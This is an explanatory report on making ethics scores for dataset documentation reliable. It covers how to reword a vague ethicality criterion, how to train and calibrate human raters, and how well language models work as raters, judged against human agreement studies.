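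The rule on claims of no risk keeps harmless datasets out of the ordinary scores. It also lets creators avoid those scores too easily, because they can give any reason. The auditor should therefore publish the reasons so that readers can check them against the data. For example, readers could see whether a dataset said to "contain only furniture" also shows people assembling it.

### One paragraph under both wordings

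Suppose a paper about a collection of street photographs contains this invented statement:

> Our images will help delivery robots move safely through cities. As with any technology, there is potential for misuse. For example, someone could use the images to find out where a pedestrian was on a particular day. We encourage users to follow all applicable laws.

Under the original wording, a rater could defend any of the three excellence scores. Under the repaired wording, the answers lead to one.

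| Wording | Score | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | This is a standard impact statement that leaves the problem to users. |
| Original | Partial | The example is more specific than most, but the creators did nothing about it. |
| Original | Full | Checklists require only a mention of negative impacts, and the creators went further by describing one. |
| Repaired | Partial | A is yes because of the sentence about finding a pedestrian. B is yes because pedestrians in the images would bear the harm. C is no because the creators only gave advice. |

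Raters might still disagree about B, since "a pedestrian" could be almost anyone. Their disagreement wouldn't change the score, because either one or two yes answers give a partial score. But the score would also hide the disagreement, so the auditor should publish the three answers as well as the total.

Stanford-ORB also gets a partial score under the repaired wording. It warns about deepfakes, so A is yes. It names only "the public" as victims, which is too broad for B, and it leaves prevention to others, so C is no. Its statement that the objects are harmless doesn't affect the score, because it describes a harm anyway.

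This result contradicts the Toronto team's reference comment, which scored the same documentation "none". The repair therefore changes what the audit measures as well as how consistently raters might measure it. Many routine warnings that describe one harm would now get partial credit, so an auditor couldn't compare the results with the Toronto scores. Full scores would probably be rare, since Liu and colleagues found hardly any impact statements that described a measure their authors had put in place.

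### The box-ticking objection

Critics of detailed criteria object that people learn to satisfy them. An author who had read the repaired criterion could write one sentence for each question, or have a language model write them, without thinking about ethics. Gebru and colleagues worried about this when they declined to make datasheets a checklist. Scores in the transparency index also depend partly on effort. Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the index team scored considerably higher, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points during the response phase.

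Narrow questions can also miss the most important ethical issue. Suppose a dataset of faces is meant for predicting who will commit a crime. Its creators could limit access to approved researchers, warn that police might wrongly stop innocent young men, and name those men as the victims. They would earn full credit, though many people would think nobody should make such a dataset. A holistic rater could take that into account. Jonsson and Svingby's review found that rubrics alone do not make judgements valid, which supports the general concern.

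Vague criteria do not prevent stock answers. Authors wrote stock impact statements when NeurIPS gave them almost no guidance, and some raters rewarded such statements under the original ethicality criterion. A specific question at least makes a stock answer harder to write. Question C is the most useful for this because it concerns something the creators did. If they write that they blurred the faces, anyone can check the images.

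Designers can also revise questions that have become too easy, as Wan and colleagues did. The average score in their index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because they made some indicators stricter. But they also scored different companies, and fewer companies submitted reports. Frequent revision makes trends harder to follow, so designers have to decide how much comparability to give up.

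The crime-prediction example is harder to answer. Adding questions would help only if the designer had foreseen the problem, and letting raters lower a score whenever something troubles them would restore the original disagreement. It is better to call the score "anticipated harm", so that nobody mistakes it for approval, and to give raters a separate space for serious concerns that the questions don't cover.

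Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a more radical alternative, an evaluation that produces questions and recommendations instead of ratings. This would suit a reviewer who is helping authors improve a paper before publication and does not need a score, but it would not show whether documentation had improved over three years. An auditor who needs that comparison can still collect raters' open comments alongside the ratings. A concern that several raters raise about different datasets is a good candidate for a new rubric question.

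## Training raters with worked cases and discussion

No written criterion covers every document, so organisations that depend on human scoring usually also train their raters by having them score practice documents, compare results and discuss the differences. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this over six rounds, and disagreement among their raters fell sharply. It is hard to tell which change caused the drop, because the team revised the rubric, gave the raters practice and introduced discussion partly at the same time.

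### The six Toronto rounds

The team began with a training round of five datasets, in which three raters learned the vocabulary, tried out the rubric and asked questions. In every round, each rater scored the datasets and justified each score in a comment. The team then used the raters' feedback to revise the rubric and toolkit before the next round. For example, raters had trouble telling findability from accessibility, so the team wrote clearer definitions and added examples.

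After round 2, the team compared the raters' comments with reference comments to find out why scores differed. The paper doesn't mention showing the reference comments to the raters, which would have made the comments a training tool too.

Disagreement reviews began in round 3. Raters read each other's evaluations, replied in writing to say whether they agreed, and changed their own scores if they wished. They then discussed any remaining disagreements. After this round, the team revised the criteria for 13 elements and added guidance on authenticity, reliability and representativeness. In reporting the final round, Bhardwaj and colleagues describe ethicality in terms of proportionality, informed consent and going further than ethics checklists require, so raters still had to decide what counts as going further.

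Round 4 tested the revised rubric on five more datasets. In round 5, four raters shared 30 datasets, with two raters on each.

| Round | Datasets | Elements | Disagreement review | Scores in dispute | Datasets with a dispute about ethicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 | 21 | No | 32% | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 21 | No | 25% | 4 of 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 19 | No | 23% | 2 of 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 19 | Yes | 7% | 1 of 5 |
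| 4 | 5 | 18 | Yes | – | – |
| 5 | 30 | 18 | Yes | – | – |

For the last two rounds, the main text of the second paper reports reliability as an intraclass correlation (ICC) rather than a count of disputes. The median ICC in round 5 was 0.90.

### Why disagreement fell

Most of the fall in disagreement came between rounds 2 and 3, and it was consistent across datasets. Even the most disputed dataset in round 3 had disagreements on fewer of its scores (13%) than the least disputed dataset in round 2 (18%). But round 3 was the first in which raters could change their scores after reading each other's. The 7% probably describes the revised scores, while the 23% describes scores that nobody had revised. If so, the comparison can't show whether the rubric had become clearer, because the raters might have disagreed just as often at first and then settled their differences.

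The earlier rounds allow a fairer comparison, because none of them had a review. Disagreement fell from 32% to 23% over those rounds, a modest improvement given how much the datasets varied. In the training round alone, the share of disputed scores ranged from 14% for one dataset to 48% for another. The rubric also lost two elements between rounds 1 and 2, so the raters were no longer scoring quite the same things.

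The datasets may also have become easier to score. Round 2 included Chicago police records, brain measurements from volunteers and a huge web scrape. Round 3 included molecules, scanned documents and video game recordings. The team chose datasets at random, but with only five per round, one round can easily contain more ethically difficult material than the next.

The numbers for ethicality are too small to establish a trend. The fall from 60% to 20% was from three disputed datasets to one. If disputes were equally likely in both rounds, at least three of the four disputed datasets among the ten would land in the training round by chance about 26% of the time. Ethicality was also one of only a few elements whose disputes declined without a reversal. Disputes about integrity, for example, fell from 80% of datasets to 30%, then rose to 40% and 60%. With 19 elements and such small rounds, a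 few would probably decline by luck.

Practice is another explanation. The same three people scored every dataset through round 4 and helped revise the rubric as they went, so they would know why its wording had changed, unlike a new rater. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the revisions from that of the raters' growing experience.

### Which scores the 0.90 describes

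Bhardwaj and colleagues don't state in the main text of the second paper whether they calculated the median of 0.90 before or after the disagreement review. Their wording suggests it was after, because they describe the double scoring and the review and then write that they measured reliability "accordingly". They also credit the review with improving consistency. They made further corrections for consistency after the review, and it's unclear whether the 0.90 includes those.

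The order matters because reliability statistics treat scores as independent judgments. The two imaginary raters from the earlier example agreed on 25 of 30 datasets and had a kappa of 0.19. If one of them adopted the other's scores on the five disputed datasets, kappa would rise to 1, but the criterion would be no clearer, and a third person might disagree with both of them. An ICC of 0.90 after a review is good evidence that colleagues could agree on scores, but weak evidence that strangers using the rubric would give the same ones.

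Reviews can also make one rater's scores less consistent across datasets. Suppose a colleague persuades a rater that a routine impact statement deserves "none". The rater changes that score but may leave similar statements at "partial" in other datasets, where nobody had flagged a disagreement. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was small, because they found little disagreement in the final round. That is weak evidence, since two raters can agree on each dataset and still treat similar datasets differently.

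The reviews were still useful because they caught overlooked passages, and an audit meant to reach the best verdict on each dataset should include them. The team only needed to save a copy of the scores before the reviews and calculate reliability from that copy.

### What the toolkit tells raters about ethics

Three of the toolkit's rules affect ethics scores most. Raters must not make excuses for missing documentation, must not answer "not applicable", and must write comments that let someone else understand why they gave the score.

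The first two rules address raters' temptation to excuse datasets that seem harmless. Raters who are sure that an element doesn't apply should report this as a fault in the rubric. This is sensible while the rubric is being developed, but it doesn't help the rater choose a score.

The checklist that NeurIPS required for Bhardwaj and colleagues' second paper would make a good practice case. They answered "N/A" to the question about broader impacts, explaining that the work did not present a dataset or benchmark, although they had published their evaluations as a dataset. The checklist allows that answer, and the evaluations probably carry little risk, but raters would have to decide whether a stated reason for skipping the question counts as discussing ethics.

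The toolkit also advises raters to search the documentation for passages relevant to each rubric element, then read all of it from start to finish in case they missed something. This suits ethics because creators may mention consent in a datasheet and harm in a conclusion. Raters also record how confident they are in each evaluation. A separate confidence rating for ethicality would be more useful, since the team could use it to decide which documents to discuss first.

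The maxim "Minimum is easy, excellence is hard" may do harm, because raters learn from it roughly how many high scores to expect, but not what earns one. Industrial psychologists once trained managers in a similar way, warning them against habits such as giving everyone high marks. In a 1980 experiment, John Bernardin and Earl Pence found that students trained this way gave fewer high ratings but rated less accurately, because they had learned what a set of scores should look like instead of how to judge performance.

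### Lessons from the two worked cases

The toolkit includes complete evaluations of two datasets, FS-Mol and American Stories. New raters will probably learn more from these than from the general rules, because the cases show the rules in use.

| Dataset | Minimum standard | Standard of excellence |
|---|---|---|
| FS-Mol (molecules) | Pass, for describing benefits, with no human data | "Fail", for no further discussion of ethics |
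| American Stories (old newspapers) | Pass, for mentioning some harms and addressing consent | Partial, for remarks on copyright and access |

A rater learns from the FS-Mol evaluation that describing benefits is enough to pass. The "fail" at the upper level should be "none", an old error in the toolkit. But the same evaluation uses "none" for other elements, so a careful trainee might wonder whether "fail" means something worse.

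American Stories sets a precedent that a few remarks on a related subject can earn partial credit. But the criterion rewards documentation that goes beyond checklists, and the NeurIPS checklist that Bhardwaj and colleagues completed has a section on licences and copyright. A trainee who knew that checklist could argue for "none". One who followed the precedent might give Stanford-ORB partial credit because its conclusion repeats that the data contain no personal information.

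Neither case receives a full score for ethicality or fails the minimum standard, so raters see no example of the best or worst documentation.

The cases are also inconsistent with the toolkit's rule about explicit documentation. Both datasets passed on authenticity although, according to the comments, there was "no explicit discussion of authenticity". Raters who notice this may conclude that they can sometimes infer what the creators had in mind, and may be just as lenient when they score ethics.

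Worked cases can also go out of date. American Stories passed on context awareness without a positionality statement because its documentation showed some awareness of social context. In the final round, papers failed that element for lacking a dedicated positionality statement. Either the revised criterion was stricter or the raters were, and either way new raters would learn the wrong threshold from the old case. The toolkit's advice is outdated too, since it describes "example 1" as a dataset about court cases, but example 1 is now FS-Mol. Whoever revises a criterion should rescore every worked case before anyone trains on it.

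These datasets were also among the least disputed. The three raters disagreed on two of FS-Mol's 38 scores and three of American Stories' scores, compared with 12 of Stanford-ORB's. Uncontroversial cases are useful for teaching the basic procedure, but raters need the most help with disputed documents like Stanford-ORB's.

### Choosing better cases

A training set should include at least one clear example of every score. It also needs borderline pairs, which are nearly identical documents that fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Comparing the two documents shows raters which detail changes the score, something they can't learn from a single example of "partial".

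The statements below are invented. They use the repaired criterion for anticipated harm, which is whether the documentation describes a harm, identifies who would suffer it, and reports something the creators did about it.

| Documentation | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "As with any technology, people could misuse these voice recordings." | None | It describes no particular harm. |
| "Criminals could use these voice recordings to commit fraud." | Partial | It describes a harm, but not the victims or any response. |
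| "Criminals could clone our speakers' voices. Users should act responsibly." | Partial | It names the speakers as victims, but only gives advice. |
| "Criminals could clone our speakers' voices, so we share the files only with approved researchers." | Full | It also reports a step the creators took. |
| "These birdsong recordings pose no risk." | None | It gives no reason. |
| "These recordings pose no risk because they contain only birdsong." | "No risk claimed, reason given" | The reason concerns the contents of the data. |

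The worked cases include the birdsong statements because the Stanford-ORB raters disagreed about low-risk datasets. Without such a case, one rater will assume that harmless data deserve full credit, while another will assume that saying nothing always deserves no credit.

Each case needs a written reason for its score that quotes the deciding words. Otherwise raters may pick up on the wrong feature, such as length if every "full" example is a page long and every "none" example is a sentence. The designer can prevent this by including an eloquent page that never describes a harm and a short statement that earns full credit.

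Short extracts are quick to score, but they don't teach raters to find the relevant passage in a long paper and its appendices. At least one case should therefore be a dataset's complete documentation, preferably with an important sentence where raters wouldn't expect it.

### Evidence from frame-of-reference training

Industrial psychologists have tested a version of this approach, called frame-of-reference training, since the early 1980s. An instructor explains each quality that raters will judge and gives examples of good, average and poor performance. The raters then score practice cases, often videos of people at work. Finally, the instructor reveals the experts' scores and explains the reasons for them.

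In 1994, David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt combined the available studies and found that this training improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. Sylvia Roch and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2012 with many more studies and found a smaller improvement of 0.50 standard deviations, which means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters. Accuracy here means closeness to the experts' scores, so the training can only be as good as the experts. Experts might disagree about ethicality, so someone has to choose a standard before raters can be trained on it.

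Much of this research took place in laboratories, and results elsewhere can be disappointing. In 2009, David Cook and colleagues published a randomised trial of a workshop that included frame-of-reference training for doctors who assess trainees. Among 31 doctors scoring videos of consultations, the ICC rose from 0.40 to 0.43 in the group that attended and from 0.43 to 0.53 in the group that had not yet attended. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

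Cook and colleagues also compared the scores that a larger group of doctors gave to real consultations in the years before and after the workshop. The ICC for these scores rose from 0.18 to 0.34, which would look like evidence that the workshop worked if there had been no trial. The Toronto results are also all before-and-after comparisons. A control group that scored the same datasets with the original rubric would have shown how much the revisions contributed.

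### Discussion within and between groups

Discussion can make raters within a group agree more without making another group more likely to reach the same verdicts. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues tested this in 2017 by recreating the panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Four panels of experienced reviewers considered the same pool of applications. After discussion, agreement increased within panels but decreased between them.

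Recordings of the meetings suggest that reviewers' comments on each other's scoring helped each panel develop its own idea of what a score meant. For instance, a reviewer might point out that someone's criticisms were harsher than the number they had given. Because these conversations differed between panels, the panels settled on different ideas.

In a 2018 analysis of the individual reviews, the same researchers found no agreement among 43 reviewers about the quality of 25 applications. The reviewers also differed in how they converted strengths and weaknesses into a score, although all had received the same instructions. The study probably overstates how much reviewers disagree, because all the applications had eventually won funding. Reviewers may well agree about which applications are hopeless and disagree only about the good ones. Elena Erosheva and colleagues showed in 2021 that looking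 only at the best proposals can reduce estimates of reliability to zero.

A Finnish experiment used a wider range of proposals and still found no benefit from discussion. Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) sent 65 medical proposals to two panels. Weighted kappa between the panels' scores was 0.23 after discussion, and also 0.23 when the researchers averaged the scores of each panel's two reviewers without discussion.

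NeurIPS ran the same kind of test on its own decisions in 2014, when two committees independently considered 166 papers. Both accepted 22 of them, and they disagreed about 43. They agreed on 74% of the papers, but mostly on rejections, and kappa works out to about 0.33. In 2021, when the conference was roughly ten times larger, it repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

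Reviewers on each NeurIPS committee could discuss a paper before the decision, but this evidently did not make the committees agree with each other. Decisions about whole papers also depend on novelty and importance, so a narrow question about documentation should be easier to agree on. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite both experiments as a reason for NeurIPS to adopt their rubric, which they think would make reviews of documentation more consistent. They may be right, but they worked as a single group throughout, so testing this would require two groups that train separately with the same toolkit and then score the same datasets.

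### A calibration protocol

The procedure below keeps the useful parts of the Toronto process and adds the checks it lacked. The numbers are suggestions for a criterion with three possible scores.

1. **Set documents aside.** Before training starts, the auditor collects enough documents for practice and for a final test, and locks the test documents away. Each score should be about equally common in the test set. Otherwise raters could agree often just by giving the most frequent score.
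2. **Teach the worked cases.** Raters score each case before they see the answer, then read the reasons.
3. **Score ten new documents independently.** Raters copy the passage behind each score and submit everything before they talk. The auditor saves these scores and calculates agreement from them alone.
4. **Discuss the disagreements.** The group identifies the cause of each one. If the cause is the wording, the auditor changes the criterion. If the wording is clear but hard to apply, the auditor adds a worked case. Any decision that exists only in the raters' memories will be lost on the next rater, so it has to go into the written materials.
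5. **Repeat with ten more documents.** Training stops when raters agree on at least nine of ten documents in two successive rounds, with no change to the rubric between them. If they haven't managed this after five rounds, the auditor should stop training and split, narrow or drop the criterion.
6. **Test fresh raters.** Two people who took no part in the earlier steps receive only the written materials and score the test documents without discussion.

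With more than two raters, the targets apply to each pair.

Meeting the stopping rule in step 5 doesn't prove that the criterion works. Two raters who would agree on only 80% of documents in the long run have a 38% chance of agreeing on at least nine out of ten. They have a 14% chance of doing so in both of two given rounds, and a higher chance if they can keep trying. The rule is a reasonable way to decide when to move on, but evidence that the criterion works has to come from the final test.

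Before that test, the auditor needs to decide how many disagreements are acceptable. With 30 documents, the fresh raters can disagree on no more than two if the auditor wants to claim that their long-run agreement is above 80%, because raters at exactly 80% would do that well only about 4% of the time. But even raters at 90% would fail this test more often than not. With 100 documents, the limit rises to 13 disagreements, and raters at 90% would pass about 88% of the time.

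Scoring a hundred documents is a lot of work, since raters in the later Toronto rounds needed about an hour per dataset to apply the whole rubric. Scoring a single criterion takes less time, and the auditor can shorten the test further by extracting the relevant passages in advance. But the auditor can't use extracts to test whether raters find those passages themselves, so some test documents should be complete.

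The auditor should also compare the fresh raters' scores with those of the trained group. If the fresh raters disagree with each other, the written materials are still unclear. If they agree with each other but not with the trained group, the trained group has probably developed conventions that aren't in the written materials. The auditor then has to decide which interpretation to keep, and shouldn't automatically choose the trained group's.

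Bhardwaj and colleagues came closest to this test in round 5, when they went from three raters to four. However, the same six people wrote both papers, so the fourth rater probably already knew the rubric well. A conference would depend much more on the written materials. When NeurIPS (2025) surveyed people involved in that year's datasets track, 155 reviewers answered, already too many for one discussion. If reviewers discussed cases in small groups, each group might develop its own standard, as the grant panels did.

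Raters can also become stricter or more lenient after training as they get used to what most documents look like. An auditor can check for this by slipping a few already scored documents into later batches, with the old scores removed. If a rater's verdicts have changed, everyone should go back to the worked cases, and the auditor should recheck the documents scored by that rater in between.

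## Using language models as raters

Human raters would take a long time to apply a rubric like Toronto's to every dataset submitted to a large conference, but a language model can do it cheaply. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for this kind of scoring, reports a cost of about $130 for 5,586 judgments, or roughly two cents each.

Someone who recommends a language model as a rater may be claiming that it gives the same documentation the same score each time, that it gives the scores people would give, or that it applies the standard the rubric's designer intended. A model can score consistently but differ from human raters, and it can match their scores without applying the intended standard.

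### How a model scores a document

The auditor first decides what text the model receives. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* describes converting PDFs of conference papers into plain text. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues added a retrieval step, which selects the paragraphs most relevant to a question before a language model extracts the answer. Either choice can hide documentation from the model. A paper's PDF leaves out what is on the dataset's website, and a retrieval step can skip a paragraph on consent because its wording is unexpected.

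A language model used as a rater may give a low score only because nobody gave it the right file. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) audited what the developers of 26 code-writing models disclose about ethical sourcing, on 20 aspects such as informed consent and fair wages. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 when they used only each model's summary page, and 2.82 when they added the papers, dataset pages and other documents it referred to. On fair wages, all 26 models scored zero until the team added those documents.

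The auditor then writes a prompt containing the criterion, a definition of each score and any general rules. The prompts for DataRubrics, the instrument in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, forbid inference beyond what a paper explicitly states, much like the Toronto toolkit. One prompt can cover the whole rubric, but Autorubric sends each criterion separately. This takes more computation, since the model processes the document again each time, but it reduces the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others.

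Most systems also require evidence, such as the quotation that ES-Trace requires behind every "yes". The ES-Trace model answers five questions about each aspect:

1. Does the document mention it at all?
2. Does the document do more than assert that someone considered it?
3. Does it specify an object, process or party?
4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
5. Does it provide something checkable, such as a link or a figure?

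The score is the number of "yes" answers before the first "no", so the model never has to choose a number.

Finally, the auditor may combine scores from several runs or several models by majority vote or by averaging. Averaging is risky on a scale of full, partial and none, because a "full" and a "none" average to "partial", a score that neither run produced. If three models split over Stanford-ORB as widely as the human raters apparently did, their average would be "partial" and would hide the disagreement, so the auditor should keep every individual score.

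### DataRubrics at conference scale

DataRubrics used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score up to 100 dataset papers per year from each of several conference groups in machine learning, language, vision and speech. The results suggest that annotation guidelines and quality checks became more common at several conferences between 2022 and 2024, but were least common at the vision conference CVPR throughout. The share of papers presenting model-generated data rose everywhere.

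There is little evidence that these labels are right. The experts' annotations of NeurIPS papers are not a reliable standard for checking them, since 26% of those the team re-examined were still wrong. The team used the model's output to help with that check, so if the team mostly re-examined annotations that differed from the model's output, 26% overestimates the error rate across all the annotations.

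The model also made some of the same mistakes as the experts, such as confusing human annotation with machine annotation. Shared mistakes count as agreement, so even a high agreement figure would have overstated how often both were right. The trends are probably more reliable than the percentages, because a constant error rate would not by itself produce a rise.

DataRubrics has no ethics dimension, so none of this tested ethics scoring. Hutiri and colleagues did include questions about consent and privacy, but they annotated all their datasets by hand and left automation to future work.

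When a rubric is converted into a prompt, the prompt and the response form can end up listing different options. In the published DataRubrics materials, the prompt defines seven options for how a dataset is used, but the form the model has to fill in has an eighth, "Training (From Scratch)". A model fills in the form without asking about the extra option, as a human rater probably would.

### Repeatability

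Xu and colleagues rescored 230 combinations of document and aspect twice. Apart from three requests that failed because the service was down, every score was identical.

Repeated runs of a language model can agree even when the criterion is unclear. The model calculates a probability for each possible continuation of a text, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Xu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely continuation every time. Suppose a model gives "partial" a 60% probability and "none" 40%. At temperature zero, it will answer "partial" on almost every run. If it instead sampled answers according to those probabilities, two runs would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), even though the criterion is no less clear.

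A small example shows what an auditor can miss. Suppose the auditor has ten documents and a criterion that gives credit for going "beyond" the usual ethics checklists.

| Documentation | Documents | "Beyond" means describing a specific harm | "Beyond" means changing the dataset because of a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock warning about misuse | 4 | No credit | No credit |
| A specific harm | 4 | Credit | No credit |
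| A specific harm and a method rejected because of it | 2 | Credit | Credit |

A model whose answers follow the first reading gives credit to the same six documents on every run, so any two of its five runs agree perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 1. A person who follows the second reading gives credit to two documents, agrees with the model on six of the ten, and has a kappa of 0.29 with it. Two people with different readings would have exposed the problem on the first day, but the scores from five runs of one model don't show that another reading was available.

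Rao and Callison-Burch report a case of repeatability without accuracy. They had several models score 80 chatbot conversations and formed some panels from repeated runs of a single model. The runs in these panels agreed with each other 86% to 98% of the time, but for the weakest model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, kappa against the reference labels stayed near zero.

### Agreement with people

ES-Trace is also the most direct of these comparisons between a model and people scoring ethics documentation. Two doctoral students independently scored 80 of the 230 combinations without seeing the model's answers. They gave exactly the same score 79% of the time, and the model matched them 69% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.87 between the students and 0.80 between the model and the students. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Xu and colleagues estimate that the model matched people 76% of the time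 over all 230 combinations.

The reported difference between the two kappas is not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.02, so the model could be nearly as good as a second person or a good deal worse.

The agreement figures also combine all 20 aspects, so they have the same problem as an ICC for a whole rubric. On the summary pages, transparency averaged 4.79 out of 5 and fair wages averaged zero. A rater who knew only that developers discuss transparency and ignore wages would already reach some of that agreement. To know whether a model can score consent, a designer needs the agreement on consent alone.

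Human ethical judgments about other kinds of text seem harder for language models to match. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares a model's ethics ratings of 74 AI-written business proposals with ratings from crowdworkers. The rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The crowdworkers were not ethicists, so this moderate agreement is only with lay opinion.

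Some auditors require a minimum accuracy before they use a model's labels. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an audit of how researchers report human evaluations of generated text, sets the minimum at 0.75 and uses the model's labels only to supplement human ones. The model judges whether a paper reports something, but not whether the reporting is adequate. This division of labour is sensible, but an accuracy threshold is a poor safeguard when one score is rare. A program that always answered "none" for excellence in ethicality would have been right about more than 80% of the papers in the final Toronto round.

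### Agreement by criterion

Rao and Callison-Burch report results for each criterion. Their benchmark has 100 invented chatbot conversations with reference labels on six criteria. A second annotation pass, made without access to those labels, covered 50 of the conversations. The table compares the second pass and a model, Gemini-3-Flash, with the reference labels.

| Criterion | Model matches reference exactly | Type of kappa | Kappa, model and reference | Kappa, second pass and reference |
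|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 87% | Unweighted | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| Response length | 81% | Unweighted | 0.552 | 0.506 |
| Naturalness | 58% | Weighted | 0.719 | 0.870 |
| Satisfaction | 42% | Weighted | 0.648 | 0.781 |
| Helpfulness | 38% | Weighted | 0.625 | 0.777 |
| Specificity | 40% | Weighted | 0.549 | 0.565 |

A language model wrote the conversations and the reference labels, so the table does not measure agreement with people, but it is useful for learning how to read such results. Factual accuracy and helpfulness have almost the same kappa, even though the model matched the reference label on 87% of conversations for factual accuracy and 38% for helpfulness, because only weighted kappa gives credit for near misses. Rao and Callison-Burch report an average of 0.687 for the second-pass column but warn that it is "not a single common-scale reliability statistic". An auditor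 who mixes pass/fail and graded criteria should report the kappa for each criterion instead of an average.

The near misses show that the model mostly avoided the middle of the scale. Of the 28 conversations labeled "somewhat satisfied" in the reference data, the model rated 27 "very satisfied" and none correctly. For specificity, it rated all 21 "moderately specific" answers "very specific". If a model did the same when scoring ethics documentation as full, partial or none, it would turn most partial scores into full ones.

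The model also overused "not applicable". It gave that answer 16 times on specificity, but the reference labels supported it only six times. A rubric that excuses low-risk datasets from scoring will probably lead to the same problem.

Language models match human raters more closely on questions with factual answers, but still not close to perfectly. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash apply yes/no criteria to university chemistry answers that people had already graded. It agreed with the human grades on 78% of 819 decisions, and on 81% when the prompt included five graded examples.

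### Applying the right standard

A model and a person can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral scenarios to people and to several models. The three strongest models matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time.

For some scenarios, people and models also selected the principles behind a verdict that something was wrong, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in either. On everyday moral scenarios, the overlap between a person and a model averaged 0.35. They take this as evidence that raters can agree on a verdict for different moral reasons, which seems right. But the overlap between two people was only 0.42, so most of the variation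 in reasons also exists between people.

A person and a model can give one document the same score for different reasons and then disagree on the next. Suppose both give credit to a set of street photographs whose creators blurred the faces and described the benefits to road safety. If the person gave credit for the blurring and the model for the benefits, they will disagree about the next dataset that has only one of these.

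A scoring program's default instructions can also introduce a standard that the rubric's designer never chose. Autorubric's basic prompt for yes/no criteria allows a document to satisfy a criterion implicitly, through context or tone, whereas the Toronto rules count only explicit documentation. An auditor who used the Toronto criteria in Autorubric without changing that prompt would get repeatable scores but apply a more lenient standard.

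Stronger models are now available and should overlook fewer passages and confuse fewer categories. But they still can't infer from the word "beyond" which checklist the designer meant, so the designer has to state it.

### Using models to find ambiguous criteria

A model's readiness to follow whatever reading it is given can be useful before an audit starts. A designer with a draft criterion could try the following:

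1. Collect about 20 passages of real documentation, including some borderline cases and some harmless datasets.
2. Score them with models from several developers. Alternatively, use one model several times, each time with an instruction to read the criterion from the viewpoint of one ethical standard, such as proportionality or research ethics.
3. Read the passages whose scores vary most, along with the reasons given.
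4. Rewrite the criterion and repeat the exercise with new passages.

Under the original ethicality criterion, a model told to consider checklist compliance might well give the Stanford-ORB appendix "none", and one told to scale effort to risk might give it "full". Under the repaired criterion, both should give it "partial". If their ratings still differ, the criterion's wording has a gap.

The second method needs a control, because a model told to give weight to consent may let it affect scores on unrelated criteria. The designer can run the same instructions on a criterion that requires no ethical judgement, such as whether the documentation names a licence. If those scores also vary with the instructions, the instructions are changing scores that should depend only on the text.

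None of the studies described here tested the whole procedure, but *Autorubric* offers some encouraging evidence. In one experiment, two models judged reports written by AI research systems against 931 yes/no criteria. They disagreed on 21.5% of judgments overall, 27.9% where the criterion called for critical analysis, and about 14% where it concerned depth, though only 84 judgments concerned depth. The rate was highest, at 37%, for criteria about quantities, which ought to be clear. That figure comes from just 30 judgments, but it suggests that models may disagree for reasons other than vague wording. In three-quarters of all the disagreements, Gemini-3-Flash gave credit and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, so much of the disagreement came from one model being more generous.

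In the table above, the four criteria with weighted kappas fall in the same order in both columns, from naturalness (highest) to specificity (lowest). So the model did worst on the criteria where a second annotation was least consistent with the first. Four criteria would fall in the same order by chance about 4% of the time. Noisy reference labels could also explain the match, since both columns use them.

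Rao and Callison-Burch caution that their breakdown of disagreements does not show that rewriting criteria would improve reliability. A proper test would use models to rank draft criteria by the spread of scores, have people score documents with the same drafts, and check whether the two rankings match. It would then repeat the human scoring with rewritten criteria.

Even if the method works, it will miss some problems. In the moral scenarios, the principles chosen by two of the strongest models overlapped by 0.69, compared with 0.42 for two people. Models this similar may all read a criterion the same way when human raters would disagree about what it means. A wide spread in the models' scores is a reason to look at the wording again, but the designer still needs to test the criterion on people when the spread is narrow.

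### Three failure signs and how to check for them

A model may give higher scores for ethical-sounding language that commits the creators to nothing. To test for this, the auditor can add a stock paragraph about malicious actors and responsible use to documentation that scored "none", then have the model score it again. If the criterion gives no credit for such language, the score shouldn't change. The auditor can also cut a full-scoring document down to the plain sentences that earned the score and check that it still gets full marks. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* describes a related precaution, in which human raters had to judge proposed actions and ignore language. Their ratings also showed the difference between single AI agents and teams of agents that had appeared in the model's ratings, so polite wording alone probably didn't cause it.

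To test whether scores depend on wording or order, the auditor can rephrase the criterion in three equivalent ways, reverse the order of the score options, and move the ethics passage to another part of the document. The original and each variant need several runs because some scores change by chance. Rao and Callison-Burch normally shuffle the answer options. When they stopped, accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points for one model and rose by 4.6 for another, but they ran each version only once and warn that random variation may be part of the difference. If rephrasing changes many more scores than repetition does, the auditor should fix the wording before trusting the scores.

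A language model may support its score with an invented or irrelevant quotation. A program can check whether each quotation appears in the document. Xu and colleagues ran this check on all 2,589 of their quotations and found every one in the documents. They also rejected real quotations that could not support the answer, such as an entry in a reference list, but these checks changed only six of 1,447 scores.

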